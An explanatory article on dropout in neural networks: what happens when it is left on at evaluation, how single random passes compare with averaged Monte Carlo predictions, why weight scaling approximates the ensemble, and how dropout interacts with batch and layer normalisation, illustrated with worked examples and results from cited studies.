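# Leaving dropout on at evaluation: single-sample accuracy, averaged accuracy and uncertainty

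## What is dropout, and how can a network trained with it be evaluated?

Dropout is a method of training neural networks in which a random part of the network is missing at every training step. A neural network is a chain of layers, each with many units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a trainable weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function to get its activation. Dropout sets a new random selection of these activations to zero at each step. The standard account is *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), which describes the method and tests it on images, speech, text and genetic data.

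Engineers normally switch dropout off after training. If they leave it on, the network gives a somewhat different answer each time it runs on the same input. They can use one of these answers or average many, and the choice affects the network's accuracy.

### One training step

Dropout is a method for reducing overfitting. A large network trained on limited data learns patterns that hold in the training set by chance and fail on new data. Srivastava and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to co-adaptation, in which units learn to compensate for each other's errors in ways that work only on the training examples. Dropout randomly removes units during training, so each unit has to be useful alongside many different sets of other units and cannot rely on them to compensate for its errors.

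For a layer with dropout rate *p*, one training step goes like this:

1. Draw a mask: for each unit, independently, a 0 with probability *p* or a 1 with probability 1 − *p*.
2. Multiply each activation by its entry in the mask, so that the dropped units send zero to the next layer.
3. Divide the surviving activations by 1 − *p*.
4. Run the rest of the network and compute the loss, a number for how wrong the output is.
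5. Work out how the loss changes with each weight, going back through the surviving units only, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The next training step uses a new mask. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates a layer of five hidden units (units between input and output) in which the mask removes the second and fifth. For that step, the output does not depend on those two units, and their gradients, which would be used to adjust their weights, are zero. In practice, a training step processes a small batch of examples. Srivastava and colleagues drew a separate mask for each example and averaged the gradients over the batch.

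A network with *n* droppable units has 2ⁿ possible masks, each of which produces a "thinned" network. All of these networks share one set of weights. Training never samples most of them and samples the others very rarely.

The gains in the 2014 paper vary a lot by task. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best comparable network without dropout misclassified 1.60% of the test images, and a plain dropout network misclassified 1.35%. Dropout reduced the error from 43.48% to 37.20% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, but only from 31.05% to 29.62% on newswire articles. Training with dropout typically took two to three times as long.

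### Why the survivors are divided by 1 − p

With some units gone, the next layer would receive less than usual, and step 3 makes up for that. Suppose a unit reads from two units below it, with activations 2 and 4 and weights 3 and 1. Without dropout it receives 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. Now apply dropout to the two lower units at a rate of 0.2. There are four masks:

| Mask | Probability | Sum received, survivors divided by 0.8 | Sum received, no division |
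|---|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 0.64 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Only the first kept | 0.16 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Only the second kept | 0.16 | 5 | 4 |
| Neither kept | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over masks | | 10 | 8 |

With the division, the average over masks is 10, the same as the unit receives with dropout off. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) give the general rule in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*. If *h* is an activation and *m* its mask entry, the next layer receives *mh*/(1 − *p*). Since *m* is 1 with probability 1 − *p*, the expected value is (1 − *p*) × *h*/(1 − *p*) = *h*.

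The 2014 paper mainly describes the older arrangement, shown in the last column. Nothing is divided during training, so the unit gets 8 on average, and at test time the engineer multiplies the outgoing weights by 0.8. The weights become 2.4 and 0.8, and the sum is 2.4 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 8, which again matches the training average.

These are two ways of writing the same network. If the older arrangement has weights of 3.75 and 1.25 in training, each 1/0.8 times as large as before, its four sums are 12.5, 7.5, 5 and 0, the same as with the division. Scaling by 0.8 at test time brings the weights back to 3 and 1. Srivastava and colleagues add that the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the starting weights must be rescaled to match. For plain gradient descent, the algebra gives a learning rate 1/(1 − *p*)² times as large in the older arrangement, about 1.56 times in this example.

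The scaling preserves only the average. No single mask in the table gives a value of 10, and the values range from 0 to 12.5. The factor that multiplies each activation has mean 1 and variance *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the dropout rate. The variance is 0.25 at a rate of 0.2 and 1 at a rate of 0.5. Matching the average at one unit also does not guarantee a match at the network's output, because the later layers are nonlinear, so the scaling alone does not explain why switching dropout off works well.

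### Two meanings of p

Here *p* is the dropout rate, the probability that a unit is set to zero. Much of the literature instead uses *p* for the probability of keeping a unit, which is one minus the dropout rate. For house-number images, for instance, Srivastava and colleagues list *p* as 0.9 for the input, 0.75 for two layers and 0.5 for the remaining three, which correspond to dropout rates of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Entering 0.9 as the dropout rate in current software would set nine tenths of the input to zero.

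The keep convention is still used in *Building a Neural Network from Scratch* (2026), with a factor of 1/*p* in training, and in Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), where a mask entry is 1 with probability *p*. Some texts mix the two conventions. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines *p* as the probability of omission, but one sentence gives the test-time multiplier as *p*. The correct factor, 1 − *p*, appears a few lines later. *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (2016) defines *p* as the probability that a mask entry is 1, then treats it as the probability of dropping in the next sentence. The two conventions agree at the popular value of 0.5, which may be why such errors survive, but at any other value the reader needs to know which one a formula uses.

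### Relatives of dropout

Several other methods add noise in training and so leave the engineer with the same choice afterwards:

- DropConnect zeroes individual weights instead of whole activations, as *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes it.
- Gaussian multiplicative noise multiplies each activation by a random number from a bell curve with mean 1; a variance of *p*/(1 − *p*) matches ordinary dropout.
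- Stochastic depth drops complete layers at random.

### Three ways to run the trained network

A classifier is a network that outputs a probability for each possible class and predicts the most probable one. A classifier trained with dropout can be run on a test input in three ways. Gardoș (2026) tried all three on the same networks, which classify political images as real or fake, in *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*.

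The *deterministic pass* is one run of the network with dropout off and the correct scaling. It always gives the same output for the same input, and its accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the highest-scoring class is correct.

A *random pass* is one run with dropout on, using one mask. Its answer depends on the mask, so accuracy on a test set varies randomly with the masks used. The *single-sample accuracy* is the average of this accuracy over masks. To estimate it, one runs the whole test set several times with new masks and averages the scores. Each run may use one mask for all the inputs or a new mask for each input. Both methods have the same long-run average, but scores usually vary more between runs with a shared mask, because a bad mask then affects many inputs at once.

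One run gives only an estimate of accuracy. In Gardoș's deepfake study, the larger of the two networks classified 592 of 600 test images correctly with one random pass per image, 582 with the deterministic pass and 579 with the mean of 20 passes. But the main table shows results for one seed (one sequence of random draws), so the single random pass's ten-image lead over the deterministic pass could be partly due to which dropout masks were drawn.

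The *mean prediction* averages the outputs of *T* random passes on the same input, class by class, and then picks the class with the highest average. Its accuracy is the *mean-prediction accuracy*. With *T* = 1, the mean prediction is the prediction of a single random pass. As *T* grows, the averaged output approaches the exact average over all masks, but computing it takes *T* times as much computation as one pass. Monte Carlo dropout, or MC dropout, is the usual name for this procedure when the user also treats disagreement between the passes as a sign of the network's uncertainty.

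"Mean accuracy" can refer to either the accuracy of the mean prediction or the average accuracy of the single passes, and the two can differ. Suppose a picture shows a cat, the only alternative is "dog", and three random passes give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The average probability is 0.57, so the mean prediction is right and its accuracy is 1, but only one of the three passes is right, so their average accuracy is one third. If the probabilities are instead 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, their average is 0.43, so the mean prediction is wrong and its accuracy is 0, while the average accuracy of the single passes is two thirds.

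The literature uses similar names for the mean accuracy of separate runs and the accuracy of averaged predictions. For their "averaged accuracy", Pan and colleagues trained 20 networks, ran each 100 times with dropout on, scored every run separately and averaged the scores. For the error of "Monte-Carlo model averaging", Srivastava and colleagues averaged the predictions first and then counted the mistakes. Plotting the two papers' curves together would therefore compare different quantities.

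### Log loss, calibration and temperature

Pan and colleagues point out that accuracy counts a correct answer at 99% confidence the same as one at 51%. *Log loss*, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, distinguishes them. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true class, averaged over the test set. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.51 gives 0.67, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The ambiguity about means applies here too, because the log loss of the mean prediction is not the mean of the log losses.

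*Calibration* is how closely a network's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated network makes predictions with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. If fewer are right, the network is overconfident, and if more are right, it is underconfident. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Valdenegro-Toro describes calculating it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. Suppose one bin holds 60 of 100 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and a second bin holds the other 40, with an average confidence and accuracy of 0.6. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

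A network can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not help distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. For example, a network that gave every input the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, would have an ECE of zero. ECE also depends somewhat on the number of bins, and there is no best number to use.

*Softmax temperature* can be used to change a classifier's confidence after training. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling first divides all the scores by a number τ. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.88 at τ = 1, 0.73 at τ = 2 and 0.98 at τ = 0.5. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the accuracy of a deterministic pass stays the same.

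In the deepfake study, temperature scaling left the larger network's accuracy at 97.0% but worsened its calibration, raising ECE from 0.067 to 0.148. Its log loss more than doubled. That increase is odd, since Gardoș chose τ to minimise log loss on separate images from the same collection, and it suggests a problem with the fit more than a weakness of the method.

### What evaluation mode does in software

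Common libraries, including PyTorch, use the version of dropout that scales in training. PyTorch's *Dropout* documentation defines *p* as the probability of zeroing, with a default of 0.5, and gives the training factor as 1/(1 − *p*). In evaluation mode, the layer returns its input unchanged.

The user has to switch the network to evaluation mode by calling `model.eval()`. Anyone who forgets leaves dropout on at test time. The network still makes predictions and raises no error, so they can report the accuracy of a random pass without knowing it.

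To leave dropout on deliberately, it is not enough to skip the call. Training mode changes other layers too. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, would go back to using the statistics of whatever batch happens to be in front of it, and would update its stored averages with test data. The safer route is to put the whole network in evaluation mode and then switch only the dropout layers back. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.dropout* the dropout layer inherits from a parent class called `_DropoutNd`, which makes such layers easy to find:

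```
model.eval()
for layer in model.modules():
    if isinstance(layer, torch.nn.modules.dropout._DropoutNd):
        layer.train()
```

This loop misses any dropout that a network applies through a direct function call instead of a separate dropout layer. PyTorch's built-in layer for attention, a component of most language models, applies dropout this way. A quick check is to run the same input twice and see whether the outputs differ, but a difference shows only that some of the dropout is on.

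The dropout rate at evaluation can differ from the rate in training. Each layer stores its own rate *p*, and if the user changes it, the layer automatically divides by the new 1 − *p*. The expected activation therefore stays the same, while the noise around it grows or shrinks. Pan and colleagues varied the two rates independently in this way.

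## Why does switching dropout off work?

The deterministic pass uses all the units at once, which never happens during training, so it isn't obvious that it should predict well. The usual explanation is that its predictions are close to the average prediction over all the masks. This has been proved for one simple kind of network, but for most others it is an approximation that works well in experiments and fails in a few known designs.

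### An ensemble with shared weights

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. Different networks make different mistakes, so the average usually has a lower error than a typical member, but training and running many networks takes a lot of computation. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, presented dropout as a way to get a very large ensemble, made up of the 2ⁿ subnetworks, with little computation. At test time they run the deterministic network, which they call the "mean network", once in place of the whole ensemble. They report that it performs about as well as an average over many subnetworks.

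The closest older method to dropout is bagging, which trains each model on its own random resample of the data and then averages the models' predictions. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2013) lists three differences. Unlike bagged models, dropout's subnetworks share weights, and most of them never receive a single training step. Bagging also computes its average directly, normally as an arithmetic mean, while dropout's deterministic pass only approximates a geometric mean of the subnetworks' predictions.

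A network with 1,000 droppable units has about 10³⁰¹ subnetworks, and a million training steps with 100 examples each would sample at most 10⁸ of them. Nearly all the subnetworks in the average are therefore never sampled in training, and they can predict well only because they share weights with those that were.

### The exact case

Suppose dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, just before the softmax. Let *h*ⱼ be the activation of unit *j* in that layer, *w*ⱼₖ the weight from unit *j* to class *k*, and *b*ₖ a trainable constant for class *k*. With dropout rate *p* and mask *m*, the score of class *k* is

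*s*ₖ(*m*) = *b*ₖ + Σⱼ *m*ⱼ*h*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / (1 − *p*)

and its probability is *P*ₖ(*m*) = exp(*s*ₖ(*m*)) / *Z*(*m*), where *Z*(*m*) is the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the classes. The geometric mean of these probabilities over masks works out as follows:

1. Take logarithms: log *P*ₖ(*m*) = *s*ₖ(*m*) − log *Z*(*m*).
2. Average over masks, weighting each by its probability. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so the geometric mean *G*ₖ satisfies log *G*ₖ = E[*s*ₖ(*m*)] − E[log *Z*(*m*)].
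3. Renormalise, which means dividing each *G*ₖ by their sum so that the results add up to 1. The term E[log *Z*(*m*)] is the same for every class, so it cancels. What remains is the softmax of the average scores E[*s*ₖ(*m*)].
4. Work out the average scores. Each *m*ⱼ/(1 − *p*) has mean 1, so E[*s*ₖ(*m*)] = *b*ₖ + Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ. This is the score with dropout off.

The deterministic pass therefore gives exactly the renormalised geometric mean of all 2ⁿ predictions.

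For example, a classifier might choose between "cat" and "dog", with the score for "dog" always 0. Two hidden units contribute 2 and −1 to the score for "cat". The dropout rate is 0.5, so each surviving contribution doubles.

| | Score for "cat" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Both units kept | 2 | 0.88 |
| Only the first kept | 4 | 0.98 |
| Only the second kept | −2 | 0.12 |
| Neither kept | 0 | 0.50 |
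| Geometric mean over masks, renormalised | | 0.73 |
| Deterministic pass | 1 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic mean over masks | | 0.62 |

Monte Carlo dropout estimates the value in the last row, which differs from the deterministic pass by 0.11. So even in the exact case, switching dropout off does not reproduce the mean prediction. Both methods choose "cat" here. With two classes, a rate of 0.5 and dropout only before the output, they always choose the same class, because the scores lie symmetrically around their average, and the deterministic pass is always at least as confident. Two methods can therefore have the same accuracy but different log loss.

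Hinton and colleagues also point out that, in the exact case, the deterministic pass always has a lower log loss than the subnetworks have on average, unless the subnetworks all make the same prediction. The reason lies in step 3. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the arithmetic means of the class probabilities add up to 1. The geometric means therefore add up to at most 1, and dividing by their sum can only raise the probability of the true class. In the example, if the animal is a cat, the log loss is 0.31 for the deterministic pass and 0.74 on average for the four masks. If it is a dog, the figures are 1.31 and 1.74. The deterministic pass is not guaranteed to be more accurate than the subnetworks are on average.

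The exact result requires that nothing nonlinear come between the mask and the softmax. The hidden layer can be nonlinear, since the network computes the activations *h*ⱼ before applying the mask. The result therefore covers the many image classifiers that apply dropout only immediately before their last layer.

### What a nonlinear layer changes

Step 4 relies on the scores being linear in the mask. If a nonlinear layer comes between the mask and the softmax, the average score generally differs from the score with dropout off.

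The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common nonlinear unit that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. If a ReLU receives the four sums from the table, 2, 4, −2 and 0, it outputs 2, 4, 0 and 0, which average 1.5. With dropout off, it receives 1 and outputs 1. The later layers then receive an activation a third smaller than its average in training.

The mismatch vanishes if the masks never move the unit's input across its bend. If the contributions are 2 and 1 instead of 2 and −1, the four sums are 6, 4, 2 and 0. The unit passes them all on unchanged, so their average, 3, is also the output with dropout off. Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013) show in *Maxout Networks* that averaging stays exact through any number of linear layers, so it also stays exact in a deep network if each layer is linear over the range of inputs that the different masks produce. They argue that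 training pushes networks towards this condition because every subnetwork has to predict well, so a unit should learn to give roughly the same activation whichever of its inputs are missing.

*Maxout Networks* compares two networks trained on MNIST digits with dropout. One uses maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions and are therefore piecewise linear. The other uses tanh units, which are curved almost everywhere. For each network, the paper reports the geometric mean of predictions from sampled subnetworks. As the number of samples grew, this mean approached the prediction with dropout off, and it got closer in the maxout network. The prediction with dropout off still had the lowest test error. The comparison fits the argument about curvature, but it involves only one network of each kind, and they differ in more than the shape of their units.

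*Understanding Dropout* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2013) also gives some theory for curved units. It describes averaging in a deep network with equations applied layer by layer. These equations replace the true mean of a unit's output with a normalised geometric mean, and the paper bounds the resulting error. For a unit with an S-shaped logistic output, this replacement is the step from 0.62 to 0.73 in the table.

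Other kinds of training noise can lack a good deterministic substitute. Springenberg and Riedmiller (2013), in *Improving Deep Neural Networks with Probabilistic Maxout Units*, altered maxout so that each unit picks one of its linear functions at random, favouring the larger ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they got their best results by averaging about 50 random runs. Always taking the largest function raised the error to 14.13%, and weighting the functions by their probabilities raised it to 15.21%. They switched ordinary dropout off in the usual way in every case, so the higher error came from removing the extra noise.

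### Checking every mask in small networks

When only some masks are sampled, it is unclear whether a difference comes from the deterministic pass or from having too few samples. Warde-Farley and colleagues avoided this problem by using networks small enough to run under every mask. Each network had two hidden layers of ten ReLU units and one output. Dropout was applied to the hidden units at a rate of 0.5, giving 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely masks.

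They used seven two-class tasks. Four were to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, such as 1 and 7, and two were to distinguish types of forest from map data. The last was an artificial task with only 100 training examples, deciding whether a point lies inside a diamond. For each task they trained 50 networks with randomly chosen training settings and ran every test example under all the masks. They then compared the error of the exact geometric mean with that of the deterministic pass, and found no significant difference on any task.

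They then compared the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean, again over all the masks. The two error rates never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points, and the relative difference rarely exceeded 20%, except on the diamond task.

This is good but limited evidence that the approximation works in networks with nonlinear hidden layers, where the theorem doesn't apply. Warde-Farley and colleagues used the deterministic pass's error on separate validation data to decide when to stop training, which may have favoured networks in which that pass does well. They also compared only error rates, which miss differences like the one in the cat example, where the two means differ by 0.11 in probability but give the same answer. And results from networks with 20 hidden units are weak evidence about networks with dozens of layers, where small mismatches have more chances to add up.

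### How much of the benefit comes from averaging?

If dropout works because it averages a large ensemble, an ordinary ensemble of similar subnetworks should also do well. Warde-Farley and colleagues tested this on the full ten-digit MNIST task. They first tried 50 training settings with dropout, and the network with the lowest validation error had a test error of 1.06%. They then trained 360 separate networks with the same settings. Each had its own resample of the data and one random mask that stayed fixed during training and testing. These networks were structured like dropout's subnetworks but shared no weights. The geometric mean of all 360 had an error of 1.66%.

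So sharing weights seems to account for much of dropout's benefit. Weights shared by a huge number of subnetworks can't adapt closely to any one of them, and this limits overfitting in a way that averaging separate networks does not. But the comparison somewhat favours dropout. The researchers chose the settings for a dropout network and reused them for the separate ones, and 360 networks is a tiny number compared with the subnetworks that share weights in dropout.

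Warde-Farley and colleagues also tested whether the noise alone could explain the benefit. They changed the training goal but kept the random masks the same. Ordinary dropout adjusts a subnetwork to improve its own prediction, whereas their method, "dropout boosting", adjusts it to improve the prediction of the whole ensemble, which they approximated with the deterministic pass. Across 50 matched pairs of networks, dropout boosting did no better on average than training without dropout, while ordinary dropout was consistently better. This suggests that the subnetworks need to learn to predict well individually, a condition that Goodfellow and colleagues' argument also relies on.

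None of this settles whether the deterministic pass should be understood in terms of an ensemble. Melis and colleagues, for example, have argued that the deterministic network is the model that dropout trains. If so, using it doesn't need to be justified by an average.

### How the gap can grow with depth

*Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* gives a theory of the inference gap, the difference between the deterministic pass and the exact arithmetic average over masks. Let *f* be the function that a layer computes, *x* its input and Γ the random mask. In the older arrangement, where nothing is divided in training, the mean of each mask entry is the probability of keeping a unit, 1 − *p*. The layer is *expectation-linear* on a set of inputs if, for every *x* in the set,

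E[*f*(*x* ⊙ Γ)] = *f*(*x* ⊙ E[Γ])

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The left side is the layer's average output with dropout on, and the right side is its output with dropout off and the correct scaling. Linear layers satisfy this everywhere, and curved ones hardly ever satisfy it exactly. The paper therefore also defines a looser version: a layer is *δ-approximately* expectation-linear if the distance between the two sides, averaged over inputs, is less than *δ*. The same definition applies to a whole network, with all the masks drawn together.

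The main theorem bounds the gap of a network with *L* layers. It uses four quantities:

- *δ*, a limit on the gap that each layer has by itself;
- *σ*, a limit on how much each layer's output varies between masks, as a standard deviation;
- *B*, the gain, which is the most that any layer can stretch a small change in its input;
- *γ*, the probability of keeping a unit.

For one layer the bound is *δ*. Each further layer multiplies the bound by *Bγ* and then adds *δ* + *Bγσ*. In other words, a layer can magnify the mismatch it receives, and it adds some of its own. For *L* layers this comes to

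Δ = (*Bγ*)ᴸ⁻¹ *δ* + (*δ* + *Bγσ*) × (1 − (*Bγ*)ᴸ⁻¹) / (1 − *Bγ*)

if *Bγ* is not 1. The product *Bγ* decides what happens as the network gets deeper. Here is the bound for *δ* = 0.01 and *σ* = 0.1:

| *Bγ* | 10 layers | 20 layers | Growth with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 | levels off |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | linear |
| 1.5 | 12 | 731 | exponential |

The product *Bγ* is a layer's gain in the deterministic network, because the older arrangement multiplies the layer's input by *γ* when dropout is off. In deep networks, the bound stays small if the layers shrink differences and becomes very large if they magnify them.

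These are upper limits, and the true gap can be far smaller. Two sets of class probabilities are never more than about 1.41 apart in the distance the theorem uses, so larger values in the table are uninformative for a classifier's final output. The theorem can show that some networks have a small gap, but not that a particular network has a large one.

It also suggests why dropout works well with a max-norm constraint, which caps the size of the weights feeding each unit and so tends to lower the gain. The paper's MNIST results give this some support. In a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units, the error was 1.19% for the deterministic pass and 1.04% for the mean of 100 random passes, a gap of 0.15 percentage points. With the constraint, the errors were 1.05% and 1.02%, a gap of 0.03 points. But three larger networks with the constraint had gaps of between 0.03 and 0.11 points, so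 the constraint does not reliably close the gap. The paper also uses the gap as a penalty that training can reduce directly.

### Batch normalisation and the variance shift

Scaling preserves the average activation but not its variance, and some layers are sensitive to the variance. Batch normalisation is the best-known example. In training, it subtracts the batch mean from each activation and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so the result has a variance of 1. In evaluation mode, it uses stored averages of these statistics instead.

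If dropout comes directly before it, the stored variance includes the dropout noise. For an activation with mean *c* and variance *v* over the data, Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, work out both values. In terms of the dropout rate *p*, the variance is

- with dropout on: (*v* + *pc*²) / (1 − *p*)
- with dropout off: *v*

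At a rate of 0.5 and a mean of zero, the stored variance is twice the variance of the layer's inputs at test time, so the normalised activations have a variance of 0.5 instead of 1. If *c*² equals *v*, the variance is a third of what it should be. The average over masks is still correct at this point, because batch normalisation with fixed statistics only shifts and rescales. Errors arise in the nonlinear layers that follow, which were trained on inputs with one variance and now receive another. This mismatch can build up through a deep network.

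Li and colleagues showed the effect on training images. At a dropout rate of 0.5, some networks classified images correctly in training mode but misclassified them in evaluation mode, with the same weights. Overfitting can't explain this, since the networks had learned these images.

Their clearest experiment changed only the stored statistics. They put dropout at a rate of 0.5 directly before the last batch normalisation in each block of four well-known image networks. After training, they ran the training data through again with dropout off to re-estimate the means and variances, and left all the weights alone. These are the test errors on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs:

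| Network | Without dropout | With dropout | With dropout, statistics re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet | 23.73% | 32.45% | 26.57% |
| ResNeXt | 17.78% | 19.04% | 18.24% |
| Wide ResNet | 19.17% | 21.08% | 20.70% |
| DenseNet | 22.58% | 31.45% | 26.98% |

Re-estimation lowered the error in every network, so the stored statistics caused part of the added error. It removed about two thirds of the added error in PreResNet but only a fifth in Wide ResNet. The rest must have other causes, such as dropout making these networks harder to train. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) had noticed the same mismatch two years earlier, in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*, and corrected it by updating the stored variances with dropout off.

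Placing dropout after the last batch normalisation layer also avoids the problem. Li and colleagues tried this with a dropout rate of 0.2 on three large networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Error rates were about 0.2 percentage points lower than without dropout.

In *How to Use Dropout Correctly on Residual Networks with Batch Normalization*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested where to place dropout in residual networks, which are built from blocks that each add their output to their own input. They trained networks with dropout at eight different positions in the block. All five positions before the block's last batch normalisation lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by 0.08 to 55 percentage points. All three positions after it raised accuracy, by at most about 1 point. In those three positions, the block adds its noisy output to an input that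 this dropout layer has not touched, which dilutes the change in variance before the next normalisation.

Kim and colleagues also disagree with part of the 2018 analysis, in which Li and colleagues argued that wide layers suffer less if there is a weight layer between dropout and batch normalisation, and that this explains why Wide ResNet tolerates dropout. Kim and colleagues measured the variances in layers of 128 to 2,048 units and found that extra width hardly helps unless training moves the average weight away from its starting value of zero.

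### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation is common in language models and in programs that predict protein structures. It rescales the activations of one layer for one input, using their current mean and standard deviation. Because it stores no statistics, it has no outdated ones to correct, but dropout causes a different problem.

Suppose the activations in a layer have mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Dropout zeroes some of them and enlarges the rest, which raises the standard deviation to about *s*/√(1 − *p*). Normalisation divides by this larger number, so an activation *h* comes out on average as √(1 − *p*) × *h*/*s*. With dropout off it comes out as *h*/*s*, which is about 5% larger at a dropout rate of 0.1. Unlike with batch normalisation, the output with dropout off therefore doesn't match even the average over masks.

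Ellmen, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting the Dropout-LayerNorm Expectation Gap Improves Protein Structure Models*, found this excess in ABodyBuilder3, which predicts the shapes of antibodies. The program builds a structure by moving each amino acid in several steps, and it calculates each move using the output of layer normalisation applied directly after dropout. On 34 test antibodies, the first move was 5.6% longer in the deterministic pass than in the average of 100 random passes. Even one random pass gave a more accurate structure than the deterministic pass, because its noise did less harm than the systematic error. Averaging more passes improved the result further.

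A simple correction gives nearly the same benefit in one pass. It multiplies the normalised activations by √(1 − *p*), with an adjustment if their mean is not zero. In ABodyBuilder3 this reduced the typical error in atom positions by 13%, from 1.18 to 1.02 ångströms. All ten models that Ellmen and colleagues tested improved on their main measure, but the gain was under 1% for the general protein predictors ESMFold and OpenFold.

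Most language models are less affected by this problem because they add the dropout layer's output to a signal that bypasses that layer before normalising. Ellmen and colleagues found that the problem almost disappeared in a few experiments with small models of this kind at a dropout rate of 0.1. They did not determine whether it returns in larger models or at higher rates.

### When subnetworks deserve unequal weight

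The average over masks, which the deterministic pass approximates, may not be the best prediction available. Scaling every unit by the same factor weights subnetworks only by how likely their masks are. If training stops early or data are scarce, some subnetworks may still be poor, and giving them less weight could help.

Yang and Jain (2022), in *Dropout Inference with Non-Uniform Weight Scaling*, tested this idea. They trained small image classifiers with dropout at a rate of 0.5 just before the output layer, and then froze all the weights. In the older arrangement, switching dropout off would multiply every activation in that layer by 0.5. They instead gave each unit its own factor between 0 and 1, kept the average of the factors at 0.5, and fitted the factors to the training data. The validation data decided which set of factors to keep. These are the mean test errors over eight runs,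 with standard deviations:

| | Same factor for all units | Mean of random passes | Separate factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.98 ± 0.20% | 9.98 ± 0.22% | 9.83 ± 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 8.37 ± 0.25% | 8.37 ± 0.25% | 8.18 ± 0.23% |

The first two columns are identical, so the deterministic pass matched the average, as it usually does. Any improvement came from aiming for something other than the equally weighted average. But the improvements are smaller than the standard deviations. Yang and Jain describe them as consistent across runs but don't report a significance test.

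The cause is also unclear. An engineer can merge the separate factors into the last layer's weights, so learning them amounts to extra training of that layer. Yang and Jain did not compare the factors with an equal amount of ordinary further training, so the gain may have nothing to do with weak subnetworks. They found that the gain disappeared when the chosen network already fitted its training data almost perfectly. That is consistent with their explanation, but also with the factors continuing unfinished training.

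## Why is one random pass usually worse than the average of many?

A random pass gives the average prediction plus some noise that depends on its mask. Averaging many passes cancels most of this noise, so the mean prediction usually has a smaller error than a single pass. For squared error and log loss, short proofs show that the error of the mean prediction is never larger than the average error of single passes. Averaging usually improves accuracy too, but it can also lower it.

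The proofs compare a random pass with the exact mean over all masks, not with the deterministic pass, which differs from that mean by the inference gap.

### Squared error

Suppose a network predicts a number, such as a price, and its error is the squared distance from the true value *y*. For a given input, let *f* be the output of one random pass, *μ* the mean output over all masks, and *V* the variance of the output over masks (the spread).

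1. Split the distance from the true value into two parts: *f* − *y* = (*f* − *μ*) + (*μ* − *y*). Only the part *f* − *μ* depends on the mask.
2. Square both sides: (*f* − *y*)² = (*f* − *μ*)² + 2(*f* − *μ*)(*μ* − *y*) + (*μ* − *y*)².
3. Average over masks. Since *f* − *μ* averages zero, the middle term vanishes, and (*f* − *μ*)² averages *V* by definition.

The result is

E[(*f* − *y*)²] = (*μ* − *y*)² + *V*

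The expected squared error of one random pass is (*μ* − *y*)² + *V*, where *μ* is the exact mean prediction over dropout masks, *y* is the target and *V* is the variance of a single pass. Averaging *T* passes with independent masks keeps the expected prediction at *μ* but reduces the variance to *V*/*T*, so the expected squared error is (*μ* − *y*)² + *V*/*T*.

For example, a unit might add two inputs, each with an activation and weight of 1. At a dropout rate of 0.5, each input contributes either 0 or 2, so the four equally likely outputs are 0, 2, 2 and 4. Their mean is 2 and their variance is 2. If the true value is 2.5, the squared errors are 6.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which average 2.25.

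| Passes averaged | Error of the exact mean | Added by noise | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| All masks | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first few passes bring most of the benefit. Going from 8 passes to 32 takes four times the computation and lowers the expected error by only 0.19. More passes can't bring the error below 0.25, because the mean is off by 0.5.

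A single pass can still be more accurate than the mean. If the true value were 4, the pass that keeps both inputs would be right, while the exact mean would have an error of 4. But nobody knows in advance which masks will beat the mean on a new input.

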